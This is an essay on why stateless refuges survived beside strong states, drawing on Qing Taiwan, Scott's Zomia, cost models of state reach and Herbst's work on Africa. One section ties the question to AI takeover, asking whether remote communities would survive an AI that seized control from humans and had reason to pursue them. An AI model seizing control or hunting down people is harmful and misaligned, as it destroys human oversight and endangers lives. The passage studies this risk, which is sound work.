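# Did historical refuges survive because states could not reach them or because they chose not to?

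## The two explanations and why the difference matters

James Scott writes in *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009), a history of upland Southeast Asia, that people without a state still occupied most of the world's land at the end of the eighteenth century, living in forests, mountains, steppes, deserts, marshes and the polar regions. Many of them lived beside far stronger states. The two main explanations of how they lasted are that rulers could not get into such places or stay in them, and that rulers could have taken them but saw no reason to. The two are hard to tell apart, as in the mountains of Taiwan, which the Qing dynasty of China claimed for two centuries but left alone for most of that time.

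The Qing annexed Taiwan in 1684 but stopped at the foothills, although it was a strong state. By 1760, according to *Taiwan in the Chinese Imagination, 17th-19th Centuries*, it had doubled the territory of its empire and brought the Mongols, eastern Turkestan and Lhasa under its rule. After a peasant uprising in Taiwan in 1721, officials set up stone markers in the foothills and at the main ways into the mountains, and later added a line of trenches and fortifications. Travel beyond the line was illegal, as the National Palace Museum in Taipei recounts in *Demarcating and Dividing*. The boundary was meant to stop Chinese farmers from trespassing on indigenous land, Roy (2021) writes in *Producing Colonial Difference at High Elevation*, and officials came to use it to classify the island's indigenous peoples. They called those who paid taxes and did military service "cooked" and those beyond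 the government's reach "raw". A Qing map from the late 1870s gives Chinese names to peaks where the government was seldom present.

All this could mean that the government did not want the mountains. A review on Bookish Asia, a site for books about the region, describes the Qing as an accidental colonizer that sent its fleet against Taiwan with no plan to keep the island, then kept it for strategic reasons, without much interest in developing it. Officials still spoke of the mountains in a similar way in 1874, when Japan was preparing an expedition against mountain peoples who had killed shipwrecked Ryukyu islanders. *Qing China's Reaction to the 1874 Japanese Expedition* (Mizuno 2009) reports that Dong Xun, a minister at the Qing office for foreign affairs, told the British that the mountain territories were beyond Chinese administration, that the whole island nevertheless belonged to the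 emperor, and that the people there could have their autonomy so long as they were not hostile to the Chinese residents. The policy changed when the Qing had new reasons to control the mountains. Japan took the Chinese answers to mean that the mountains belonged to nobody, and landed troops. Meanwhile, trade was booming in camphor, which workers distilled from trees in the mountain forests and which was used in early plastics and smokeless gunpowder. The Qing lifted the ban on entering the mountains and set soldiers to cutting three routes through them, as the National Palace Museum describes in *A New Policy of "Opening Up the Mountains"*.

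Later events fit the other explanation about as well. In 1886 the governor, Liu Mingchuan, sent troops against the Atayal villages of Dakekan, a northern district whose waterways linked the camphor forests to a port. A chief elder led thirteen groups to surrender, and two communities that held out gave way after a month of attacks and cannon fire. The surrenders did not last. Roy thinks Qing officers probably saw submission where the Atayal saw diplomacy between equals. In 1887, after an epidemic, raids on the lowlanders picked up again, and the troops burned the settlements they blamed. In 1891 a militia sent to punish one village lost twenty men and a cache of guns, and government forces later razed the village. By 1892, after many deaths, the garrisons stood a little further forward, and the Qing gave up on subduing Dakekan. Since they failed even with artillery and a strong motive, the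 officials of the 1720s may have drawn their line at the foothills because they had a fair idea of how hard the land beyond it would be to subdue.

Neither reading is secure. The minister's words are poor evidence of motive because Japan wanted redress for the killings, and by disclaiming control he also disclaimed blame. The failure of 1892 does not prove that the Qing were unable to subdue Dakekan. Governments often drop a campaign long before they have used all the resources they could raise, and Japan, which took over the island in 1895, did subdue Dakekan nearly two decades after the Qing gave up. The long quiet before 1874 fits both explanations, since a government may leave a place alone because it cannot take it or because it does not want it.

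### What counts as a refuge, and what counts as reaching it

A refuge is a place where people live outside the effective rule of a state that is near enough, or strong enough elsewhere, to threaten them. The definition includes the threat because if no state could harm the inhabitants, their survival would need no explanation.

Refuges were places where a state found it hard to establish and maintain its authority, and they need not be high, small or cut off. Scott points out that swamps, deserts, mangrove coasts and even the open sea have served as refuges, and that in the Andes, where the good farmland was high up, the states were in the mountains and the stateless people in the humid lowlands. The upland belt he studies, which he calls Zomia, runs from northeastern India to Vietnam, covers about 2.5 million square kilometres and is home to some 80 to 100 million people from minority groups.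 Its inhabitants traded briskly with the lowlands, and many of them, on his account, descended from lowlanders who had fled taxes, conscription and forced labour.

"Effective rule" needs a more careful definition, because a state can reach a place to different degrees. It can raid the place and leave, hold it by keeping a force there, or govern it by taxing and administering the people. A state may raid a place for centuries without ever governing it. Scott quotes a British administrator in Burma who complained that the jungle fever killed his troops and that "a column could only penetrate the jungle and move on", which is raiding without holding. The Qing in Dakekan could burn a village and keep a line of armed posts along the edge of the hills, but they taxed hardly anyone behind that line.

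A claim that a state "could not reach" some people therefore needs to specify what the state was trying to do to them. The early kingdoms of Southeast Asia did not govern the hills, but they depended on captives from the surrounding country, whom they seized in war or bought from slave-raiders. *Standoffish States* (Slater and Kim 2015) describes a modern counterpart, in which a government uses raw force to terrorise and destroy its strongest challengers in a region but does not try to administer the population afterwards. The absence of a tax office is therefore weak evidence that the inhabitants were safe. An attacker that wants people's taxes has to stay and govern them, whereas one that only wants them gone may need only raids, provided it can find them and keep coming back.

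### Four reasons to leave people alone

A state might have left a refuge in peace for a century for any of four reasons, which we can tell apart using four quantities. *C* is the cost of control, or what the state would have to spend each year on soldiers, officials and transport to hold or govern the place. *B* is the most it could raise for that purpose. *Y* is the yield, or what it would gain from the place in taxes, labour, land or resources. *T* is the threat, or the harm that the people in the refuge do, or that the state expects them to do, to it or its subjects if it leaves them alone.

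If *C* is greater than *B*, the place is inaccessible. The state may want it badly but will fail to take or keep it, even if it spends all the money it can raise. If no amount of money would help, for example because every garrison dies of fever, *C* is in effect infinite and the place is still inaccessible.

If *C* is within the state's means but greater than *Y* + *T*, the state could take the place but would be worse off. This inequality covers two of the four reasons. The land may yield too little to pay for its own control, and the people on it may be harmless. Either can change without the other, so a campaign is worthwhile on a barren hillside if raiders live there, or in a peaceful valley if it contains silver.

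The last reason is restraint. *C* is affordable and smaller than *Y* + *T*, but the state still leaves the people alone, on principle or because its own law forbids it to interfere. The Qing boundary somewhat resembles this, since it kept Chinese farmers off indigenous land. But the autonomy that the minister described in 1874 lasted only as long as the mountain peoples kept the peace, and Roy describes the older policy as a way of limiting friction on the frontier. That is closer to an absence of threat than to a principle. Slater and Kim warn more generally that a state that keeps its distance from people is not necessarily well disposed towards them.

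Writers weigh these quantities differently. Scott thinks states mainly want to extract resources, which makes yield the most important consideration, and that they have tried to administer stateless people wherever they had the means. On that view, a surviving refuge is mostly a sign that the state was weak. Slater and Kim object that states vary far more than this in how much they want to rule. In their view, rulers most want to prevent political challenges, so a region without officials may be one that the government judged "too risky or unimportant to govern". They argue that unwillingness to govern should be treated as a separate cause from inability. The political scientist Jeffrey Herbst allows for both causes. In *The Challenge of State-Building in Africa*, he calls projecting authority over inhospitable, thinly settled land the fundamental problem facing the continent's state-builders.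 He also argues that African rulers could weigh the costs of extending their power against the benefits, because no hostile neighbours forced them to hold their frontiers at a loss.

Both inequalities can hold at once. Steep, thinly settled country is expensive to control and also poor, so *C* may exceed both *B* and *Y* + *T*, in which case the state can't take the place and has no reason to. Within a single paragraph, Scott describes the early periphery as "fiscally sterile", because people who foraged, herded or moved their fields were hard to tax, and as out of range, because its people were scattered and transport was bad. Deciding which of the two protected the inhabitants then means asking whether the state would have gone in if it had been able to, and whether it would have succeeded if it had wanted to.

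Refuge peoples also tried to avoid rule by scattering, moving often and farming in ways that were hard to tax. This made them harder to control and reduced what states could gain by controlling them, but the question here is what states were able to do and what they wanted.

### Why it matters which explanation is right

A refuge that survives because a state cannot reach it falls once the state gains the means, such as a road or a drug against the fever. A refuge that survives because the state is indifferent can last a hundred years beside a road. It falls when someone finds ore there, or when its people become dangerous or a government comes to believe that they are. What residents can do to protect themselves also differs. Moving further away helps if the state wants them but cannot reach them. If it could easily reach them but has no reason to, distance matters less than having nothing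 worth taking and giving no offence.

Indifference also offers no protection from by-product harm, which is the destruction of a refuge by something not aimed at its people, such as logging, mining, settlement or disease. Scott writes that lowland farmers moved into the hills of mainland Southeast Asia, or governments moved them there, until they outnumbered the existing inhabitants. Some of this was deliberate policy and some happened because farmers wanted land, but the outcome for the hill peoples was much the same.

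People who study AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humans, ask this question because remote communities seem most likely to survive it. If distance protected such communities in the past because states lacked the means to reach them, it might not stop an AI with much better means. If it protected them because nobody had a reason to go there, the survival of remote people would depend on whether a capable AI had a reason to pursue them.

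The disappearance of most of the old refuges does not settle which explanation is right, because the two kinds of protection tended to disappear together. Scott ends his account of Zomia at about 1950 because, he argues, railways, all-weather roads, aircraft and the telegraph had by then transformed the relation between states and hills. But in the same period industrial economies found uses for the periphery's oil, timber, metals and hydroelectric sites, and governments adopted the idea that a state should control its territory right up to the border. *C* fell while *Y* and *T* rose. In Taiwan, too, the camphor boom and the Japanese landing came within a few years of each other. The informative cases are those where only one kind of protection disappeared, either because land that was still worth nothing became easy to reach or because a government badly wanted a place that was still as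 hard to enter as ever.

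## Economic models of how far a state extends its rule

A state that weighs only costs and gains will govern a place if it can pay for control and would gain more than control costs. In symbols, *C* must not exceed *B*, and *Y* + *T* must exceed *C*, where *T* counts only the harm that governing would stop. The Greek geographer Strabo used this reasoning around the start of the first century AD to explain why Rome had no garrison in Britain. In the translation on The Celtic Literature Collective, he estimates that collecting tribute would take at least a legion and some cavalry, and that the army would cost as much as the tribute brought in. Rome was also earning customs duties on British trade, which it would have had to lower if it demanded tribute. A state can earn something from people it does not rule, so *Y* should include only what governing them would add. The emperor Claudius still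 invaded in AD 43, either because the costs and gains had changed by then or because he had reasons that Strabo left out.

The second-century historian Appian describes a purer case of indifference. He writes in his preface that he had seen ambassadors from poor peoples in Rome offering themselves as subjects, and that the emperor refused them because they would be of no use to him. Rome would not have had to fight these peoples, so inaccessibility can hardly explain the refusal. But Appian admired the empire, which gave him a motive to write that Rome did not want the lands it did not have.

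### Power falls with distance

The best-known model of how distance limits a state's power is the loss-of-strength gradient, which the economist Kenneth Boulding proposed in 1962. A state is strongest at home and grows weaker as it moves away from its borders, or in Boulding's words, "the further, the weaker". Pickering (2012), in *Proximity, maps and conflict*, reproduces one of Boulding's simpler diagrams, which plots strength against distance as a line sloping down from the stronger state's home strength.

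The same idea gives a formula for refuges. Let *S* be the state's strength at home, *g* the strength it loses with each kilometre, and *R* the resistance that people at distance *d* can put up. The state prevails where *S* − *gd* is greater than *R*, which means out to a distance of (*S* − *R*)/*g*. Halving *g* doubles that distance, so better transport can bring a refuge within range even if the state is no stronger at home.

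In Boulding's diagram, state A is stronger than state B even on B's own ground. In Boulding's terms, B is not "unconditionally viable" because it lasts only as long as A leaves it alone. A refuge in B's position survives because A chooses not to conquer it, whereas a refuge beyond the point where A's strength drops below the local resistance survives because of distance.

Distance on a map is a poor guide to where that point lies. Pickering gives the example of Washington and Mexico City, which are about 3,000 kilometres apart although their countries share a long land border and fought a war in 1846. He also cites de Vree's observation that the distance between two places need not be the same in both directions, since people in a strong position can reach their attackers more easily than their attackers can reach them. This fits hill peoples, who could raid a plain whose soldiers struggled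 to climb up to them. For such a refuge, both *T* and *C* would be high.

Strength is also very hard to measure. In 1962 Boulding thought it could be done with difficulty, but by 1989 he had decided it was "virtually impossible". Researchers still argue about how much the gradient matters, and *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) contends that students of international conflict have neglected it. *The Supply Side Determinants of Territory and Conflict* extends the gradient by adding economies of scale in violence. It reports an experiment in which participants were more likely to end up with exclusive territories when the fixed cost of entering a conflict was higher. This supports the logic of the model, but an experiment can't show what kept historical armies out of the mountains.

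The gradient concerns only what a state is able to do. Pickering discusses it alongside a framework from the political scientist Harvey Starr, who distinguishes opportunity (whether two states can physically reach each other) from willingness (whether they want to). These are close to the two explanations of why refuges survived. The models economists built in the 1970s are mostly about willingness.

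### The state as a tax collector and as a firm

*A Theory of the Size and Shape of Nations* (Friedman, 1977) assumes that territory goes to the nation that values it most as a source of revenue. According to Friedman's summary, quoted on the blog Isegoria, nations then take the shapes that maximise their combined revenue after collection costs. The result depends on what they tax. Taxes on trade favour large nations, because a trader can avoid a small one by taking another road, and several small ones along the same road may each charge so much that little trade remains. Rent from land favours small nations, because land cannot move and a ruler gains little by controlling more of it from one capital. Workers can leave, so a state that taxes labour wants either closed borders or a culturally uniform population, whose members would find it hard to live among foreigners.

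In this model, land stays outside every state only if no ruler could collect more from it than the collecting would cost. Econlib's *State formation* (2011) suggests that the early American frontier was like this, because reaching the settlers probably cost more than the government could have collected from them in taxes. But such a frontier also reduces tax revenue at home, because taxpayers can move there. A ruler who depends on labour may therefore want to close a refuge even if it would yield nothing itself. On Scott's account, the lowland kingdoms of Southeast Asia lost people to the hills in this way, and that loss belongs in *T*.

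Allen (2022), in *The Topography of Nations*, develops a related idea using detailed geography. In the model, rulers extract resources and carry them to the capital, and land goes to the state with the lowest transport cost. Allen finds that the model's borders come close to the observed boundaries of Europe. This is good evidence that transport costs help determine which of two states gets a district, but much weaker evidence about why no state governed a refuge at all.

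Richard Auster and Morris Silver, in *The State as a Firm* (1979), compare states to businesses that compete for territory. Rosa, in *The Industry of States and the Society of Nations*, explains that on this view a state produces order, measured by the territory on which it keeps order. As Herbst summarises the model in *The Challenge of State-Building in Africa*, the state expands until its average costs are rising. Average cost, which is what the state spends per unit of territory, can fall at first because protection is cheaper on a large scale. *A Theory of the State* gives two examples, a radar station that covers many people's land at once and a large force that overwhelms a small one at little cost to itself. The book adds that the second example probably holds in open terrain. In a swamp or a gorge a large army loses much of that advantage, so average cost should start rising sooner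 in difficult country.

Why the average cost eventually rises is less clear. Rosa, in *The System of Nation-States*, writes that administration costs more as the bureaucracy grows and that public services get worse as the state serves more people. He illustrates the growth of bureaucracy with a state in which each superior can oversee five subordinates, so 10 field workers need 3 administrators and 100 need 25. The larger state has more layers but slightly fewer administrators per hundred field workers, 25 instead of 30. Something else must push up the average cost, such as distance or information lost between layers.

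The cost and yield of the next valley are also a better guide to whether to take it than average cost is. Josselin (2010), in a lecture on the economics of the state, puts the limit where extending the border would cost more than it would yield. The two rules can give different answers. If the next valley costs more to run than the average district but yields more than it costs, a ruler who wants revenue will take it, even though average cost rises. Auster and Silver's rule makes more sense if competition forces every state towards its cheapest size, as it does firms in a textbook market.

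Neither rule includes a limit on what the state can raise, but Grossman and Mendoza (2002) include one in their theory of empire building, which covers cases from Rome to Nazi Germany. An empire in their model chooses between peaceful annexation, annexation under threat and attempted conquest, and the choice depends partly on how far it can finance its army. *B* represents this limit. A conquest might repay its cost several times over and still be impossible for a ruler who can't pay the soldiers in the first year. A refuge can also fall to superior force without a battle, through annexation under threat.

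*On the Number and Size of Nations* instead weighs the economies of scale in a large country against the disadvantages of a large and varied population. Those disadvantages could well discourage a state from absorbing hill peoples with their own languages and customs. But the model assigns everyone to a country, so it cannot explain why some people belonged to none.

All these models also treat the state as though one person received the gains and paid the costs. Coats and Pecquet, in *The Calculus of Conquests*, show that this can be misleading for republican Rome. They start from the historian Edward Gibbon's view that Augustus gave up expansion because remote wars had become harder and the conquests "more precarious, and less beneficial". Rome had taken its rich, weak and nearby neighbours first, so each later conquest tended to cost more and bring in less. Gibbon did not consider how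 these gains and costs were divided within Rome. Generals had sole discretion over the movable booty, which they shared with their troops, while others bore much of the cost. On rough estimates, warfare and its proceeds supplied 72 per cent of the state's revenue between 200 and 157 BC, and warfare took up 85 per cent of its spending. A general could profit from a campaign on which Rome as a whole lost money, so he might still attack a people too poor to be worth conquering for the treasury's sake.

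### Changing what control means, and holding land at a loss

Herbst's more basic objection to cost models of this kind is that rulers can change what counts as controlling land. In these models, states are "system-takers" that have to accept a fixed standard of control, just as a firm in a textbook market is a price-taker that has to accept the going price. Controlling a region may require only enough soldiers to secure it, or it may require roads, telecommunications and local government. If rulers agree to accept the lower standard, the cost of control falls even though the terrain, the army and the budget are unchanged.

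This means that a state's border can move past people in a refuge without anything else changing. A map of recognised borders would show that the state had expanded, but the people in the hills would still pay no taxes. *C* therefore depends partly on what other states will accept as proof of control.

Herbst also separates the cost of conquest, which a ruler has to pay at once, from the cost of consolidation, much of which can wait. A state may therefore be able to conquer a district cheaply but not afford to administer it. Costs also tend to rise in jumps. A state can often expand a short way beyond its existing base with the soldiers and officials it already has, but it needs a whole new set of resources to rule a distant region. A smooth line like Boulding's leaves out these jumps, so it may not show why a state stopped at the last district it could supply from an existing fort.

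The political scientist Charles Tilly suggested that rulers might extend their control further than tax revenue would justify in order to protect profitable land. In a passage that Herbst quotes, he writes that European rulers tried to keep a secure area from which they could profit, and around it "a fortified buffer zone, possibly run at a loss". The zone loses money if one counts only taxes, but its garrison may be worth the cost once the ruler includes the value of protecting the land behind it. The danger is that a rival state could attack through the area, whatever the local people do, but it enters the calculation in the same way as *T*. This danger can grow without obvious limit because it depends on what rulers fear. Lord Salisbury, the British prime minister, complained that his military advisers would garrison the moon to prevent an attack from Mars.

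A state may therefore build a fort in a poor valley on a contested frontier but not in an equally poor valley elsewhere. The Japanese landing of 1874 made the mountains of Taiwan more like a contested frontier for the Qing.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a state spends £1 a year to control each square kilometre of a territory, and each inhabitant would pay £0.50 a year in tax after the expense of collecting it. The state breaks even at an average of two people per square kilometre, who together pay £1. In general, the break-even density is the cost of control per square kilometre divided by the net tax per head, whatever the size of the territory.

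Suppose only one person lives on each square kilometre. The 10,000 inhabitants would pay £5,000 and the state would lose £5,000 a year by governing them, so it leaves them alone. The table changes one thing at a time and assumes that governing the territory would end any raids from it.

| Change | Cost of control (£) | Yield (£) | Damage prevented (£) | Net gain from governing (£) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
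| None | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0 | −5,000 |
| A railway lowers the cost | 4,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| A mine adds to the yield | 10,000 | 13,000 | 0 | 3,000 |
| Inhabitants raid the state's subjects | 10,000 | 5,000 | 6,000 | 1,000 |

Any of the three changes makes it profitable to govern the territory, but in the last case raiding is more profitable. A yearly expedition that burns villages and then withdraws costs £3,000 and prevents £5,000 of the damage, so it nets £2,000, twice as much as governing. The state therefore attacks the inhabitants every year but leaves them outside its rule.

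With both the railway and the raids, governing nets £7,000. An expedition would net only £5,000 even if it cost nothing, so the state now stays to govern. Cheaper access can therefore turn a state that sends expeditions into one that governs, even though the inhabitants are no richer or more dangerous than before.

Density matters so much here because the cost of control in the example depends on area. If it depended on population instead, say with one official for every thousand people, thin settlement would not affect whether governing was profitable. Assuming that cost depends on area is reasonable for most remote country, because a larger area needs more patrols and roads. But a people who all lived in one accessible valley of a large, empty territory would be much cheaper to tax than their average density suggests.

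### Telling "could not" from "not worth it"

Suppose that two states each border a territory like this one. The richer state can raise £20,000 a year for control and the poorer one £8,000. The richer state could pay the £10,000 that control costs, but would lose by it. The poorer state can't pay, and would lose by it even if it could. At first, neither state has any officials there, so a visitor, or a historian with a map from that year, would see the same thing in both places.

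The two states act differently once someone finds the mine. The richer state moves in with the soldiers and roads it already has. The poorer state now wants the territory just as much, but its £8,000 buys a column of troops and a few forts that it cannot hold. It fails, perhaps several times, until something like a railway lowers the cost to £4,000. Raids from the territory would have the same effect as the mine, except that the richer state might send yearly expeditions instead of governing the territory.

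This gives a test for real cases. If indifference protected a refuge, the state should take it once it becomes more valuable or more threatening, even if the state's means haven't changed. If inaccessibility protected it, the same change should lead to failed attempts, and the state should succeed only after its means improve. A fall in the cost of access is less informative by itself, because it can end either kind of protection. In the example, the railway lets the poorer state reach the territory and makes it worth taking for the richer one. If the yield had been only £3,000, however, both states would have stayed out even with the railway. When a refuge survives even though the state can afford to reach it, inaccessibility can't explain its survival.

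The test needs care because a state's means may grow when a place becomes more valuable. If silver is discovered there, a government can borrow against the mine to hire soldiers. The discovery then raises *B* as well as *Y*, so a quick conquest no longer proves that the state could have conquered the place before. Rulers who know they would fail may also never try, which leaves a record much like that of rulers who did not care. A failed campaign is ambiguous too, as at Dakekan. Soldiers who march into the hills and out again every year may have failed to hold the country, or they may have done what their government wanted.

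The models also do not account for restraint, or for incidental harm such as the smallpox that settlers might bring into a territory their government does not want.

More generally, the models do not supply the values of *C*, *B*, *Y* and *T*. Historians need estimates that do not depend on the outcome, such as population densities, travel times, army budgets, or the figures that officials wrote down before their government decided whether to go in. If they instead infer from a state's absence that it found the place not worth having, every surviving refuge confirms the theory of indifference, and no possible case could count against it. The inaccessibility theory becomes equally untestable if they treat every absence of officials as proof that the state could not have sent them.

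## Herbst's argument that African rulers governed only where it paid

Africa is a good place to test the cost models because rulers as different as precolonial kings, colonial governors and the presidents of independent states faced much the same land there. In *States and Power in Africa* (2000), Herbst treats the physical setting as a constant and looks at how successive rulers responded to it. He argues that each extended power about as far as the benefits justified the expense, which left large areas thinly governed or not governed at all.

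### Few people on a lot of land

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 18 per cent of the world's land surface, but as late as 1900 Africa had only 5 to 7 per cent of the world's people. In the book's opening chapter, *The Challenge of State-Building in Africa*, Herbst calculates population densities from estimates by the demographer John Durand. The table gives some of these densities in people per square kilometre.

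| Region | 1500 | 1750 | 1900 | 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 1.9 | 2.7 | 4.4 | 13.6 |
| Europe | 13.7 | 26.9 | 62.9 | 99.9 |
| Japan | 46.4 | 78.3 | 118.2 | 294.8 |
| China | 13.4 | 22.2 | 45.6 | 91.1 |
| Former Soviet area | 0.6 | 1.6 | 6.1 | 11.6 |
| Latin America | 2.2 | 0.8 | 3.7 | 16.3 |

Europe's population density was about seven times that of sub-Saharan Africa in 1500 and about fourteen times in 1900. Sub-Saharan Africa did not reach Europe's 1500 density until about 1975.

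Herbst first argues that low population density makes it more expensive to rule a given number of people. Suppose again that a state spends £1 a year to control each square kilometre. At the population densities of the year 1500, it would spend about 7p on each European and 53p on each African. A tax of 20p a head would raise well over the cost in Europe but less than half of it in Africa.

The figures are rough. Herbst uses the midpoints of Durand's ranges, and for 1750 the estimates of Africa's share of the world's population run from 6 to 11 per cent. Even at 11 per cent, Africa would have been far emptier than Europe. In some places, such as the Great Lakes region and the Ethiopian highlands, the land could feed many more people than average. These areas had the longest traditions of centralized states, and their rulers could at times control the periphery directly, as Herbst's argument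 would predict.

Two other features made territory even harder to govern. A West African country may run from the coast through forest and savannah to near-desert, and Herbst thinks a government needs a different way of ruling each zone. Transport was also difficult. Africa's coastline has few inlets for such a large interior, and rapids and seasonal shallows interrupt most of the rivers. People in northern Africa adopted the wheel in ancient times but later abandoned it because they could not build enough roads over such terrain and distances.

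### Wars for people and cattle

Abundant land also affected what rulers fought over. Herbst argues that fighting for territory makes sense only if vacant land is scarce enough to make a conquest worth the money and men it takes. He dates this scarcity in Europe to the fifteenth century, when populations grew, first in Italy and later elsewhere. A ruler who neglected an outlying district could then lose it to a neighbour. Rulers therefore fortified their frontiers, raised taxes, enlisted soldiers and put officials into distant communities. Frederick the Great called frontier fortresses the "mighty nails" that held a ruler's provinces together.

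In precolonial Africa, where land was available to all, rulers had less reason to seize it. War was continual in many places, but its main purpose was to capture women, slaves, cattle and treasure. An army could take these home without staying to hold the ground.

This is why Herbst treats conquest and consolidation as separate expenses in Africa. A European war for territory left behind much of the organisation and infrastructure that a government could then use to rule. An African ruler who defeated a distant people still had to pay to build these, and he risked little if he didn't, because no neighbour was likely to occupy and hold the land. In the earlier terms, *C* was high while *Y* and *T* were low.

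As in early Southeast Asia, communities outside the kings' rule could still lose people to the kings' raiders. Herbst regards the slave trade, especially in the eighteenth century, as part of how African states grew, since they grew by capturing people. His argument explains why states did not govern the communities they raided, but not how those communities survived. Distance, hiding places and defences may have mattered a great deal in keeping the raiders from taking everyone.

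### Governors and presidents

The Europeans who divided up Africa in the late nineteenth century had much richer states behind them than the kings they displaced, but Herbst finds that they too did little to extend their rule inland. By 1900, 28 of the 44 colonial capitals were on the coast. The British governed Nigeria from Lagos, with about 18,000 people, rather than from Ibadan, with about 200,000. In the Gold Coast, now Ghana, they chose Accra over Kumasi, an older centre of power inland. Colonial officials ran Mauritania and Bechuanaland, now Botswana, from towns outside their borders. Herbst concludes that the colonizers cared more about their links with Europe than about the interior.

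The count of capitals is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Ships arrive at the coast, so even a government that intended to control the interior would probably start there, and many of the colonies were very new in 1900. A government with a coastal capital could have had no interest in the interior, or it could have not yet managed to get there. The two capitals outside their own colonies are stronger evidence, since a government trying hard to control a territory would be unlikely to run it from a neighboring one.

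Herbst has better evidence from the settler colonies, almost all of them in southern Africa, where the state did extend its reach comprehensively. In Southern Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, white settlers who expected to stay permanently built an efficient and brutal state that protected them from market forces and dispossessed many Africans of their land. A colonial state could evidently govern the countryside when it had a strong enough reason to, which suggests that the neglect elsewhere was due in good part to indifference.

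But the colonies in this comparison differed in more than motive. Settlers pay taxes, serve as soldiers and take jobs as officials, so they raise *B* and lower *C* as well as adding to *Y*. They also tend to choose places where they can stay healthy and farm. Herbst notes that the colonizers founded Nairobi, Salisbury and Windhoek to meet the logistical and health needs of white conquerors. Southern Rhodesia may therefore have been easier to govern than the colonies that Europeans neglected.

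Colonial forces could be violent even where colonial government was thin. In *Political Science as an Obstacle to Understanding the Problem of the State* (2004), a hostile review of Herbst's book, Chege recalls the German extermination of the Herero in what is now Namibia. He also quotes the diary of Richard Meinertzhagen, a British officer in the Kenyan highlands who ordered his men in 1902 to kill everyone except children. Chege accuses Herbst of calling the colonial conquest "astonishingly peaceful", but in the opening chapter Herbst uses those words only about the transfer of power at independence. The massacres are compatible with Herbst's account of costs, since a government can send troops to kill and leave without paying for courts or roads. But they show that colonial troops could reach people whom the government found too expensive to administer.

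The nationalist movements that took over at independence had few links with the countryside. The new leaders kept power largely by satisfying the towns with subsidies that the poorer rural majority often had to pay for. They could neglect remote districts with little risk because other African states rarely tried to conquer them.

Much of Herbst's evidence from this period, however, is about weakness. After the economic crisis that began in the late 1970s, governments lost revenue, and tax collectors, census takers and agricultural advisers disappeared from many rural areas. Zimbabwe's army was reputed to be one of the continent's more competent, but a parliamentary report found that only 5 per cent of its vehicles worked. In one brigade, 70 per cent of the troops had been off duty for a year or more to save money. Herbst also quotes the political scientist Michael Bratton, who writes that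 political elites "wish to extend the authority of the state over scattered populations" while peasants resist them. On Bratton's account, these rulers wanted to govern the countryside but had not managed to, rather than deciding that it wasn't worth the money.

### Inaccessibility inside the cost argument

Herbst says his argument is not geographical determinism, because African leaders could respond to their surroundings in several ways. Yet he also cites the continent's daunting geography as one reason why Europeans colonized it only in the late 1800s, although it is close to Europe. They had colonized Latin America hundreds of years earlier because it was easier, despite being much further away. By his account, the African interior was protected from Europe partly because Europeans had trouble getting into it.

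Europeans may still have delayed taking the African interior because they expected to gain too little from it. Latin America had silver as well as easier access, and Europeans could buy slaves on the African coast without governing the places the captives came from. The delay therefore does not show whether European states were unable to meet the cost of taking the interior or thought it was not worth the cost.

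Some readers take Herbst to mean that states chose not to govern remote areas, and others that they could not. Boone (2012), in *Territorial Politics and the Reach of the State*, a survey of explanations for uneven government, cites him for the view that states weigh the costs of projecting power against the benefits. A government will therefore stay out of a district that is remote, sparsely populated and poor in resources, unless it faces a threat from there, and its absence is a "rational choice" rather than a failure. Chege, summarizing Herbst's book, writes that colonial powers left the interior alone because they lacked the soldiers to control it and because the terrain limited how far they could travel. Herbst's language allows both readings, since calling a place too expensive to govern can mean that it costs more than it is worth or more than the ruler has.

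Low population density makes the two explanations especially hard to separate, because it can limit both a ruler's means and the yield of the land he might take. A king whose own subjects are few and scattered collects little tax from them, so *B* is low. Colonial governments are more informative, because the rich European states behind them could have paid for much more control than they did.

There is also some direct evidence of what colonial officials thought. Boone reports that French rulers routinely distinguished *l'Afrique utile*, where an administration seemed worth building, from *l'Afrique inutile*, which produced less than it cost to administer. This is almost exactly the comparison of *Y* with *C*. It supports Herbst's reading better than the location of the capitals does, although officials who had failed to control a region would also have had reason to call it useless.

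### Sparsely settled countries with strong states

The economist James Robinson, who reviewed Herbst's book in 2002, pointed out that some former colonies, including the United States and Australia, were sparsely settled in 1500 but have strong governments now. Chege develops the Australian case, writing that Australia has two people per square kilometre, compared with 28 in sub-Saharan Africa, and that only 7 per cent of its soil is classed as arable. Independent Australia has also fought no border wars. If Herbst were right, Chege argues, Australia should be one of the most politically desolate places on earth. He concludes that the initiative of state-builders matters much more than nature or war.

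Herbst could reasonably answer that Australia and the United States had many permanent settlers who wanted a state to protect their property. Chege's own figures also weaken the comparison. He says nearly 60 per cent of Australians live in the country's south-eastern corner, so a government can rule most of them without spending much on the desert. Russia had rivals who fought it for territory, so Herbst's argument would not predict a weak state there, even though his table shows the area of the former Soviet Union as even emptier than sub-Saharan Africa in 1500 and 1750. Australia is the harder case because, like Africa, it lacked such rivals.

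This answer helps to explain why Australia has a strong state, but it relies heavily on settlement, and settlement undermines the idea that low density protects people. Europeans took the land of the Aboriginal peoples of Australia and many Native American peoples even though these peoples lived at low densities. A state that depends on taxing people gains little from a district with few inhabitants, but settlers who want the land itself may gain as much from it as from a crowded one, and they face fewer defenders. Herbst's argument therefore works best for rulers whose wealth came from taxing or capturing people, as it did for many precolonial kings, and much less well for governments acting on behalf of farmers who wanted the land.

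Robinson also raised the slave trade. Herbst takes Africa's low population density as given and says that he is not competent to explain it. But if slavers removed many people and made it dangerous to settle in the open, low density was partly a result of politics and can't be treated purely as a background condition. According to Herbst's table, the population density of sub-Saharan Africa rose by about 40 per cent between 1500 and 1750, while Europe's nearly doubled. The slave trade may well explain some of that difference, but it cannot easily explain the sevenfold gap that already existed in 1500, before the Atlantic trade had grown large. This part of the objection therefore weakens his argument only to a limited extent.

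The trade is harder to reconcile with any reading of Herbst in which the hinterland survived because nobody wanted anything from it. He writes that precolonial leaders mainly exploited people outside their own polity. A king who profited from seizing people beyond his borders had some reason not to make them his subjects. He would still be weighing the advantages and disadvantages of governing them, but he might prefer to leave them ungoverned so that he could keep exploiting them.

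### Bargains with rural elites

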